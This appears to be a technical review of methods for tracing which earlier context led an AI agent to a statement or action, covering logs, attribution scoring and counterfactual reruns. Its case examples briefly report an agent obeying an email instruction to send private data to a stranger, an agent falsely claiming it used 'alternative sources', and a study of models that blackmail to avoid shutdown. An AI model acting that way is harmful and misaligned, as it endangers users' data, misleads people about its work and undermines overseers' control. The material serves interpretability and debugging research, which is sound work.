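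In other cases the missing history exists, but outsiders can't read it. OpenAI lets developers compress a conversation into an encrypted item, which its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers may then drop the earlier messages. The model can still use what the item carries forward, but an open model can't score its contents. To trace answers later, a developer would have to keep the earlier messages, and even then would not know which details the encrypted item kept.

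### Work split between agents

When one agent delegates a task to another, each has its own transcript. The main agent might ask a second agent to research hotels and receive a three-sentence report. If the report arrives as a tool result, Tokengeist's rule links it to the request for research and skips the searches and judgements that produced it. A full trace would have to continue into the second agent's transcript to find what produced the report, then return to the first transcript wherever the report drew on the original request. Tang and colleagues' benchmark contains no conversations of this kind, so it is unknown how well their method would work on them.

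The transcripts may also be gone. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider a document written by several agents that someone then copied into an email without the names or logs. Their method must be set up before the agents write, because it gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its word probabilities. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, measures how strongly each agent's pattern appears, and looks for points where a different agent's pattern becomes the strongest.

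Nian and colleagues report that this recovers which agent wrote each passage even when the text no longer marks the boundaries between passages. But knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't show which agents influenced it. If a planning agent told a writing agent to include a false claim, the passage would carry only the writing agent's pattern. The order of passages doesn't establish influence either, since agents may have worked in parallel or exchanged messages that never appeared in the final text.

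### What execution logs can and can't show

Software that runs an agent can record each tool call, its arguments, its result and the files it changed. These records are more reliable than attention for establishing some of the arrows in a provenance graph. If the log stores an identifier with each call and its result, a reader can match them without guessing.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, show how to rebuild such a graph from logs that contain no explicit links. Their software collects identifying strings from each tool result, such as file names, web addresses and storage IDs. If a later call uses one of these strings in its arguments, the software draws an arrow between the result and the call. It treats weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that would make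 information flow backwards in time. It keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's edits separate so that a reader can judge them differently.

Exact matching should work well for the lookup chain in the airline conversation, where an ID passes from one call to the next. It would miss turn 24, because "eligible" appears in neither the customer's message nor the database record. A common value such as "2" could also match by coincidence. So far Wu and colleagues have annotated 10 logs by hand, with 234 links in total, and describe the results as preliminary. Using exact matches for tool arguments and a scorer only for prose would reduce the number of steps where the scorer could make a mistake.

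Even a perfect log shows only that information was available or that a program passed it along. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish using something from depending on it. A log can show that an agent read a document, but determining whether the agent would have acted differently without it requires a rerun, an ablation or some way of tracking influence as the program runs.

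Memory is a particular problem because it connects separate conversations. An agent may save a note about a customer in March and retrieve it in June. Tokengeist's tool rule would link the note to the June retrieval, even though the mistake may have occurred in March. Wang and colleagues found that the memory systems they reviewed usually record writing and retrieval to some extent, but do much less to flag outdated or conflicting notes. None fully checks a note against its supporting evidence. Most logs are also easy for their owner to alter, and none of the logging systems in the survey is reported to have protection against later editing. This matters if the company that runs the agent must also answer for a wrong refund.

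To let developers explain an agent's actions later, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and using the rest of the budget to make runs replayable. Logging every token would produce far more data but still wouldn't show what would have happened if the insurance field had been different.

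## How is influence followed through a long chain of reasoning?

Logs and turn-by-turn tracing treat each message as a single block. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in one message before it answers, and a single attribution pass then credits most of the answer to that reasoning. Three methods address this problem. CAGE adds up the influence along every path through the reasoning, FlashTrace attributes the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the prompt, and DeltaTrace treats the reasoning as part of the output to be explained.

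### Adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE to work with any base scorer. It has three steps:

1. For each generated token, score every earlier token, including those the model generated.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide each token's scores by their total so that they sum to 1.
3. Add up each prompt token's influence over every path that leads to the target.

Step 2 produces a token influence graph, which can be written as a square table A. Row i contains the shares that token i draws from earlier tokens. If T contains the raw scores, then

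$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

The trace ends at the prompt tokens, so their rows contain only zeros. Suppose the prompt has two parts and the model generates two tokens.

| | Prompt part 1 | Prompt part 2 | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Second generated token, direct shares | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second generated token, all paths | 0.58 | 0.42 | passed on |

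The first token accounts for 0.6 of the influence on the second token, and part 1 accounts for 0.8 of the influence on the first. This indirect path adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to part 1's direct share of 0.1, for a total of 0.58. Part 2 gains 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on top of its direct share of 0.3, for a total of 0.42. Part 1 therefore has more influence on the second token overall, even though part 2's direct share is three times as large.

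For longer texts, A² contains the paths with two arrows, A³ those with three, and so on. The total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. A series like this could grow without limit, but here it ends. Every arrow runs from an earlier token to a later generated one, so a path can't return to a token it has left. With G generated tokens, no path has more than G arrows, and all higher powers of A are zero.

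The prompt's shares sum to 1 because no generated token keeps any credit. All of the first generated token's credit goes to the prompt. The second token's credit goes partly to the prompt and partly to the first token, which passes its share on to the prompt. The same holds for every later token. The paper also writes the sum out step by step, but read literally, that formula counts only paths of one or two arrows. Implemented that way, it loses some credit when there are three or more generated tokens, so the closed form is safer.

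In the earlier pencil problem, 60% of the credit for the final step went to the model's own multiplication. If the multiplication depends equally on the number of boxes and the pencils per box, CAGE raises their shares from 5% to 35% each, while the sale's share stays at 30%. The three sentences then have similar shares, as they should if the answer depends on all of them.

On the padded arithmetic problems, CAGE raised coverage of the necessary sentences in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scorer. When the scorer replaced whole sentences, coverage rose from 19–26% to 42–44%. The three losses all involved Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one), either alone or multiplied by attention. Each loss was under one percentage point, too small to show that CAGE did harm. With Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B, coverage was about 15% with or without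 CAGE, so adding up paths does not correct for a scorer that is wrong at each step.

Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measure how fast the output's probability falls. CAGE beat the usual procedure in all 120 comparisons. Average gains were 11% to 16%, but gains varied widely between scorers. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions such as how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name, CAGE lowered the score from 0.305 to 0.230 with sentence replacement on Qwen3 8B, where lower is better. With another scorer on a fact-listing task, it lowered the score only from 0.185 to 0.184.

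### What the shares leave out

Clipping and normalising stop influence from growing or changing sign as it multiplies along a path. If each token's scores added up to 3 instead of 1, a path of five steps could multiply the credit by 243. Negative scores would also make the sign flip from step to step. Walker and Ewetz saw both problems when they used raw scores. With sentence replacement on Qwen3 14B, CAGE improved the deletion score from 0.179 to 0.139 with normalisation, but didn't improve it without. With attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, normalising made no difference on the 14B model and slightly worsened the score on the 8B model. Normalising seems to matter most for scorers whose raw values vary a lot.

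CAGE's shares sum to 1 even when the prompt had little influence on the answer. If a model remembers a bridge's opening year from training and barely uses the document in its prompt, CAGE still scales up the scorer's small scores and divides all the credit among the prompt's sentences. The shares can be used to rank those sentences, but not to detect that the answer came mostly from memory.

After clipping, a sentence that lowered the answer's probability also looks the same as an irrelevant one. Clipping can hide support too. Suppose a sentence in the prompt makes the model less likely to raise an objection, and the objection would make the answer less likely. The sentence then supports the answer through two negative steps, but CAGE sets both to zero and so misses this support.

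CAGE also assumes that a later step uses every part of an earlier one equally. Suppose a model writes "60 pencils, and 8 pens on a separate order", then uses only the 60. Because CAGE works sentence by sentence, it would pass some credit back to the pens. Tokengeist has the same problem with whole turns.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to judge such indirect credit. The model lists three of five facts, and CAGE is used to explain the second and third. CAGE also credits the prompt sentence behind the first listed fact. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model tracking what it has already listed to avoid repeating itself. That is plausible, but the formula would credit the sentence whenever the scorer gave any weight to the first listed fact, whatever the reason.

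### Treating the reasoning as one target

CAGE needs scores for every generated token, so Walker and Ewetz reduce the work by scoring sentences instead. If the scorer works by replacing text, one run with a sentence replaced gives the new probability of everything after it, so 100 prompt sentences and 200 reasoning sentences need about 300 runs. Methods that need a separate calculation for each output token are much slower.

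FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, attributes a whole span at once. In each layer, an attention head updates token i by adding up vectors from the tokens it can see. Token j contributes a vector vⱼ multiplied by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. Its total contribution to a span S is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

Because vⱼ is the same for every token in the span, the software can add up the weights first and then multiply the vector by the total once. A vector may contain 4,096 numbers while a weight is a single number, so this saves a lot of arithmetic when the span is long.

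FlashTrace then measures how important the contribution z is to the span's combined state y:

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\right)$$

‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in y. The score is how much this sum would shrink if the contribution were removed from the state, or zero if it would not shrink. Pan and colleagues say the score measures how much information a token passes on, not its causal effect. They took it from an earlier method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), which attributes one output token at a time.

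FlashTrace gets past the reasoning in extra rounds called hops:

1. Attribute the answer to all earlier text. Let ρ be the share that falls on the reasoning.
2. Make the reasoning the new target, weighting each token by the credit it has just received, and attribute again.
3. Multiply the prompt's new scores by ρ and add them to its scores from step 1.

In the two-token example, one hop gives 0.58 and 0.42, the same as CAGE. With longer reasoning, one hop doesn't trace all the credit back to the prompt. If 80% falls on the reasoning each time, the prompt gets 20% directly and another 16% after one hop, leaving 64% in the reasoning. This changes the ranking only if the missing credit would have been divided differently from the rest, which is likely when some facts enter the reasoning much earlier than others.

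FlashTrace's reported speedup of more than 130 times over IFR comes from a test with a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, where FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes. Tool-using transcripts usually have a long input and a short target instead. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, which was only 1.4 times as fast as IFR (12.7 seconds) and slower than AttnLRP (2.6 seconds).

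Memory may matter more for long inputs. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace used 35 gigabytes of memory when it stored the attention weights. Recomputing them layer by layer reduced this to 13 gigabytes but took 42% longer. The memory needed to store the weights grows with the square of the input length, so recomputing would be the only practical choice for a long transcript on most machines.

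### How much does another hop add?

Pan and colleagues' figures for MorehopQA don't support their claim that one hop "significantly improves faithfulness". RISE and MAS are both deletion scores, so lower is better.

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| IFR, single pass | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 | 0.209 |
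| IFR, traced through each reasoning token | 0.116 | 0.193 |

FlashTrace has nearly all of its advantage over IFR before the first hop, so the advantage must come from something other than tracing through the reasoning, most likely from treating the answer as one span. The last row suggests that tracing does help when the method handles each token separately, though this took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace may lose some of this benefit by merging all the reasoning into one weighted sum. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vectors with opposing meanings could cancel out in such a sum, though they did not see this cause harm.

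The evidence that longer paths matter is stronger for images. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which sums over all paths much as CAGE does, but for models that read images as well as text. It also measures how much masking the image, the text or both lowers the response's probability, and uses the results to make image and text scores comparable. Counting only direct influence gave the image 0.7% of the credit for the answer. This share rose to 1.6% with paths of up to two arrows, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. Leaving out the indirect paths worsened the deletion score for images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273. A model that describes a picture early in its reasoning may then work mainly from its own description, which would explain why so many steps separate the image from the answer.

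Longer paths can also lead to tokens that mean little to a reader. Pan and colleagues warn that FlashTrace sometimes gives formatting and connecting words more credit than their meaning justifies. But the model may rely on these tokens. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, built a similar graph from attention weights, discarded the paths that never reach the answer, and measured how much influence flows through each token. Many of the tokens with the most flow were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. On school maths problems, blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed 45.9% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. Credit on a comma may therefore be correct, but it doesn't show which fact the model collected there.

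Another weakness of FlashTrace is that when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, none of them may rank near the top. Pan and colleagues advise treating its results in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

### Keeping the minus signs

DeltaTrace drops both the hops and the clipping. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, start from a measured change in probability:

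1. Run the model on the original prompt and recorded response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.
2. Replace every prompt token to be explained with the end-of-sequence marker, keep the response as it was, and run the model again.
3. Work backwards through the network, dividing the difference between the two totals among the replaced tokens.

Ordinary gradients can't do step 3 accurately, because they give the slope at only one point (a tangent). DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs (a secant). In the earlier example with three sources, the log-odds rise from −2 with none of them to 2 with all of them, and the log-probability rises by 2.00, so the slope is 2.00 / 4 = 0.5. Multiplying the sources' contributions of 3, 1 and 0 by this slope gives scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the measured change.

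A real network needs such a rule for every operation. Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both may differ between the runs. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average of the other. The change in value gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the change in weight gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which together account for the whole rise of 1.6. In general, for weights P and values V, with bars for averages over the two runs,

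$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

Because no operation adds or loses credit, the tokens' scores sum to the measured change in log-probability. Adding the scores of the tokens in a sentence or passage gives its score. The exact total doesn't prove that the credit is divided correctly, since scores of 10 and −9 have the same sum as 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting a joint effect equally is also a convention.

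Signed scores are useful when part of the prompt made the response less likely. In Liang and colleagues' main example, a passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the question concerns "the author of the play". A method that clips negative scores would give zero both to a name that had no effect on the response and to one that made it less likely. For an agent, signed scores could distinguish a rule that had no effect from one it overrode. If the airline's instructions had required a doctor's note, a clearly negative score for that sentence would suggest that it made the refund promise less likely but didn't prevent it.

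DeltaTrace normally explains the reasoning and the answer together. In the pencil problem, the sentence about the boxes gets credit for making the multiplication likely, even if it has little direct effect on the final answer. But abandoned reasoning counts too. If a model spends 900 tokens on a failed approach and 100 on the one that works, the sources of the failed approach could get most of the credit. Explaining only the answer is an alternative, but the recorded reasoning would then stay fixed and might again get the credit instead of the sources.

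DeltaTrace's extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, because it rebuilds the attention weights in small blocks instead of storing the full table. It also works with linear attention, in which the model updates a fixed-size memory at each token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. Such a layer has no ready-made table of weights between an answer and each earlier word, so DeltaTrace passes credit backwards through the memory updates. On 16 examples with an ordinary attention model, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and 18.8 gigabytes, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace with one hop.

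### Wins, losses and a change of ranking

On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The three tasks where it lost all required the model to retrieve the values of several keys hidden in a long text. The table also shows how much of the annotated evidence each method placed in the top tenth of its ranking.

| Task | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace | Evidence found: FlashTrace | Evidence found: DeltaTrace |
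|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MorehopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |
| Retrieving two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Retrieving four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Retrieving eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |

On Qwen3.5 9B, which combines ordinary and linear attention, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by RISE and 12 by MAS.

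DeltaTrace does well partly because it explains almost exactly what the test measures. Both add up the log-probabilities of the full response and replace prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence marker, while FlashTrace starts from the answer alone. This overlap with the test probably helps DeltaTrace most on MATH, where the reasoning makes up much of the response. The comparison is fair for explaining the whole response, but it is weaker evidence that DeltaTrace is better at finding where the answer came from.

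In the retrieval results, DeltaTrace oddly found more of the evidence but did worse when the test deleted text in the order DeltaTrace ranked it. This may be because its slopes connect only the full prompt and the fully masked one. The test also passes through 19 partly masked prompts in between, and a straight line may fit those poorly when the response depends on eight separate facts.

FlashTrace's lead over IFR also depends on the setup. Pan and colleagues tested both methods on two versions of a task in which the model follows a chain of variable assignments through a long text. They reported that FlashTrace ranked 70% and 76% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, while IFR ranked only 14% and 25% there. When Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison, IFR scored 81% and 70%, and FlashTrace 72% and 68%. They ranked only tokens from the passage, so the question and other surrounding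 text could no longer take up places near the top, which probably explains most of IFR's improvement. Someone who only wants to know which part of a document mattered could get the same benefit by leaving the question out of the ranking.

### What the three methods assume

| | CAGE | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text usually explained | chosen output sentences | final answer | reasoning and answer |
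| Route through the reasoning | all paths | one hop | none; the reasoning is part of the target |
| Negative influence | set to zero | set to zero | kept |
| Stand-in for removed text | depends on the scorer | none needed | end-of-sequence marker |
| Prompt's scores sum to | 1 | at most 1 | measured change in log-probability |

CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace all divide influence into parts that add up to a total, although influence in a network isn't naturally additive. CAGE and FlashTrace multiply shares from separate steps, so an error in one step carries over to the next. DeltaTrace gets the total right for one pair of runs but gives little information about other changes to the prompt.

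The choice of replacement token matters most for DeltaTrace, which replaces all the chosen tokens at once. A prompt made up mostly of end-of-sequence markers is very unlike a model's normal input, and a word "supports" the response only in comparison with that marker. CAGE can use the same marker, but when it scores by replacement, it changes one sentence at a time. The marker is even riskier in a chat, because many models also use it to end a turn. Replacing a 300-token database record could then insert 300 end-of-turn markers into the conversation.

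All three also keep the recorded text fixed, so none of them can replace a rerun.

### Crossing a tool call

In all these tests, the model reads one input and writes one response. Most of the retrieval tests used about 1,000 tokens of context, and the longest context that Pan and colleagues report was 4,096 tokens. Yuan and colleagues say they have not yet tested VTRACE on longer interactions with agents. Dong and colleagues' method needs a marked answer region, such as the final answer, but an agent's tool calls can matter as much as its last message.

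CAGE would be fairly easy to extend to user messages. Each new message could have a row of zeros, like the original prompt, so credit would stop there. Arrows would still run only from earlier to later text, and the sum would still be finite.

Influence is harder to follow through tool results. If the insurance record in turn 9 has a row of zeros, the record keeps all the credit, and the user ID that retrieved it gets none through that route. If the record passes all the credit back to the call, the database gets none for supplying the insurance field. A row could keep part of the credit and pass on the rest, but the model's internals can't determine the proportion, because a program wrote the record. Looking up a different ID would show that the result depends on the ID, but not how to divide credit between the ID and the database when the answer needs both.

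DeltaTrace cannot compute a slope through an outside program. If someone replaces the user ID but keeps the recorded lookup result, the ID gets credit only for its effect on the text the model wrote. Including the tool call in the target span would at least give the ID credit for its effect on the call's arguments. Including everything the agent wrote would cover all the calls, but the target would then contain the agent's greeting as well as its refund promise.

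If the software drops old reasoning between turns, each of these methods must be run separately for every assistant turn, on the text the model had at the time, instead of once over the saved transcript.

A sensible design would trace influence across tool calls with logs or Tokengeist's rule, and within each assistant turn with one of these methods. The scores for individual sentences could then determine which part of a turn to explain next. Testing this would require transcripts that preserve the reasoning and mark dependencies within each turn. Tang and colleagues' benchmark marks them only between turns.

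## Which earlier step led an agent to act, and must the agent be run again to find out?

A tool call is text, so the methods that explain a statement can also explain an action. If an agent issues a refund, we can score each earlier step by how much it raises the probability of that exact call, without running the agent again. But people who ask why an agent acted often want to know what would have prevented the action. Scores computed on the recorded transcript can't establish that, because if a step were removed, the agent might take different steps and still issue the refund.

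### Revealing the history step by step

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score a recorded transcript in two stages. They split it into components, each of which is a single message, thought, tool call, tool result or retrieved memory. In the first stage they show the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, and each time record the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

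$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

The gain gᵢ is the credit for component i. In the paper's motivating example, a customer asks for an update on a delayed parcel, and the agent issues a refund instead because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high ratings. With invented numbers, the scoring might look like this.

| Component revealed | Log-probability of the refund call | Gain |
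|---|---|---|
| the customer's question | −40 | – |
| the agent's plan to look up the parcel | −38 | 2 |
| a memory of highly rated refunds | −12 | 26 |
| the tracking record | −11 | 1 |

A gain of 26 means that the memory raised the call's probability by a factor of about 200 billion, though even at the end this exact wording has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance.

The gains depend on the order of the components. In the earlier example of two documents about a bridge, the answer's probability is either 0.1 or 0.9. If either document is enough, the first raises the log-probability by 2.2 and the second adds nothing. If the model needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 2.2. A Shapley value averages over both orders, but the temporal gain uses only the order in which they occurred.

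This changes how the method treats a restatement. In the airline conversation, the insurance record and the health reason come before the judgement that the customer is eligible, so the method can credit them before the judgement appears. In practice, though, it can still credit the agent's own words. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, an agent playing a fitness coach recommends gentle exercises to a user with a knee injury. The coach's earlier reply about the injury had the highest gain, above the message in which the user reported it. That may be correct, since the coach also chose the gentler plan in that reply, but someone who wants the original source would have to trace the reply as well.

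The second stage scores the sentences within the components that gained most. Each sentence s gets two scores, which are added together. Drop is its leave-one-out score, computed on the transcript C up to and including that component. Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action alone:

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

Suppose the log-probability is −12 with everything up to the memory, −30 without one sentence of it, and −20 with that sentence alone. Drop is 18, Hold is −8, and their total is 10. The log-probability for the full text cancels out, so the total is the log-probability with the sentence alone minus the log-probability with everything except the sentence. Hold helps when two sentences contain the same fact, because each can score well alone even if removing it changes nothing.

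### Eight trajectories

Qian and colleagues apply the method to eight agent runs, all from Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal advises a user against buying an expensive laptop. The user buys it anyway and reports that it helped them earn $800. When the user later asks about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommends it. The user's report about the laptop had the highest gain, and within it the sentence about the $800 scored highest. In another run, an email contains an instruction to send private data to a stranger, and the agent obeys. There, the method picked out the email, then the instruction within it.

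Such scores can expose a false explanation. In a third case, an agent failed to find a report the user had described, wrote a training manual anyway, and said it had used "alternative sources". The user's request had the highest gain, which suggests that the agent built the manual from the description in the request.

To test the second stage, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept those that all five had marked. The top-scoring sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time with drop-and-hold scoring and 81.25% of the time with leave-one-out or ContextCite. These rates fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16. That gap could come from drop-and-hold winning on two components and losing on none, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if the methods were equally good.

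The test also leaves larger questions open. It compares sentence scorers only within components that the first stage has already chosen, so it doesn't measure how often the first stage chooses well. The annotators judged what looked influential, and methods should easily match their judgments in cases built around one conspicuous cause. A harder test would include runs in which a dull sentence changed the action and a striking one did not.

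### Scoring every reasoning step

Anyone debugging an agent may also want to know how its intermediate thoughts depend on each other. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this for a single recorded chain of reasoning with a method they call AttriCoT:

1. Remove one sentence of the question or the reasoning.
2. Run the model once over the remaining text and record the average log-probability per token of every later sentence.
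3. Repeat for every sentence, then fit a linear formula for each later sentence that predicts its log-probability from the earlier sentences present.

Like CAGE with a scorer that replaces text, this method needs only about one pass per sentence. If the fit has no penalty on non-zero weights, the third step returns the leave-one-out differences, since each pass removed one sentence. The method can therefore miss the effect of a fact that appears in more than one sentence. Adding an equal number of passes that removed two sentences at a time barely improved the results.

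Wei and colleagues ran deletion tests on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. AttriCoT beat the closest alternative, which masks a sentence and measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. On school maths problems, its lead ranged from 3% to 19%, depending on the model. The test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT, like the test, removes text and measures the log-probability of the recorded words.

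The question's sentences also score highest in importance, relative to earlier reasoning, for the first sentences a model writes. Their scores then decline and usually rise again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check an answer it has just reached, but they have not yet confirmed this explanation.

### Regenerating the rest of the reasoning

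Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the text after a changed sentence change too. For each sentence S in a chain of reasoning, they have the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it. They then discard the continuations from before S whose first new sentence T means much the same as S, and compare the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = \text{KL}\left[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\right]$$

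One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, and its chance of answering correctly declines over several sentences. The chance jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, because that conversion leads to the correct answer. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses sentence 13 because the model has only made a plan at that point.

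The two methods also disagreed across the 20 chains of reasoning in the study. Calculations scored highest for importance with forced answers, while plans and sentences where the model doubts itself or backtracks scored highest with regeneration. This makes sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow, because the model would then redo a removed calculation in other words.

Bogdan and colleagues also masked attention to each sentence while keeping the recorded text, which estimates direct effects between sentences. The correlation between these scores and the regeneration scores averaged 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This is too low for masking to replace regeneration, although it takes less compute. Bogdan and colleagues still see the correlation as evidence that the methods support each other, since the scores measure partly different things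 and sampling adds noise.

They chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem it nearly always solves, hardly any sentence would affect the answer, because almost every continuation reaches the same one.

### Running an agent again

With an agent, a rerun can also change what a tool returned. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five possible changes at a step: sample the agent's action again, force a particular action, replace the tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. The agent then continues several times, and the effect is the difference in how often the run ends badly.

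Redrawing an action has the side effect of redrawing every later step. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, illustrates this with an artificial run of four steps. The second step is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is an action that copies the retrieval 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action, and the other steps have no effect. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the action were both 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows, for each step, the average change in the outcome when that step is redrawn.

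| Step | Later steps drawn afresh | Later steps reuse recorded random numbers | Later steps kept as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, does nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, does nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When each rerun draws new random numbers, the useless first step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because redoing it also redoes the retrieval. To correct for this, Shah blames the latest step that still has a clear effect, which here is the action. Reusing the recorded random numbers picks out the retrieval instead. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the first identifies when the outcome became settled and the second identifies which choice made the difference.

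Reusing random numbers can also hide a real cause. In one run out of ten, the action does the opposite of the retrieval. If the reused numbers keep it opposite, changing the retrieval moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions, and the effect is exactly zero. In real agents, the same random number may also pick unrelated words once two runs contain different text. Shah and Mahale both tested their calculations on artificial runs like this one, so how well the calculations work on deployed agents is unknown.

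In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran such an experiment on a real search agent. For 1,000 HotpotQA questions, they deleted one document at a time from the results the agent had read and let it continue from there. One question asks for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful document names her as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. A reader given only that document couldn't answer the question, but the agent needed her name for its next search.

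Across 23,322 deletions, the median effect on the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns was zero. A document's usefulness to a fresh reader was almost uncorrelated with the effect of deleting it (−0.026). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that about 36% of documents helped the agent without helping the reader, but this figure is less informative than it looks because only 3% of documents helped the reader at all. They describe no reruns with every document left in place, and deleting a document made the final answer very slightly better on average. Some of the apparent help may therefore come from differences between runs that the deletions didn't cause.

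### Failures that fix themselves

A rerun needs a control in which nothing changes. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this control in a benchmark where a model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action. Software restores a simulated shop's back office to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the new action's.

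Canale and Soulis had kept only failures that rarely recovered when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action. Yet in the control, where they repeated the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If they had not subtracted this rate, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points after the subtraction.

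A successful repair still doesn't establish where a failure began. In one run, the agent sent a customer an inadequate email at step 43. Rewriting the email led to success in all five continuations. Looking up a particular order at step 34 also led to success in three of five, compared with none when the agent repeated its original action there. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for steps whose replacement turns failure into success, and a run like this has at least two such steps.

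The experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced single replies with "Acknowledged" needs the same control. They had selected conversations that went badly, so some would have improved on a rerun even without an edit. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they also reran the model without changing the reply. The edited runs still scored 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so rerunning alone doesn't explain the improvement. But 35 of the 219 edits gave a worse result than the unedited rerun, while 57 gave a better one.

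### When the agent finds the same thing again

If someone deleted the insurance record from turn 9 of the airline conversation and reran the agent, it would probably find the record missing, look the customer up again and make the same promise. The record's total effect would then be close to zero, even though the recorded promise relied on it. Fixed-transcript scoring gives the agent no chance to recover, so it may give the record a high score if no later turn repeats its content. The two results are compatible because fixed-transcript scoring measures what this promise relied on, while rerunning the agent tests whether deleting the record would have stopped it.

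Reasoning models recover in the same way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model blackmails someone to avoid being shut down. When they removed a sentence from the model's reasoning, the idea often came back later, so they kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed away and only then compared the outcomes. By the ordinary measure, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important. With the new method, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important, while statements about the model's survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on what it did.

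For the airline agent, the equivalent would be to keep the insurance record out of the whole run. An empty database might only show how the agent handles errors, so changing the insurance field to "none" would be a better test. The change has to cover both the database and the transcript, or a second lookup would contradict the first.

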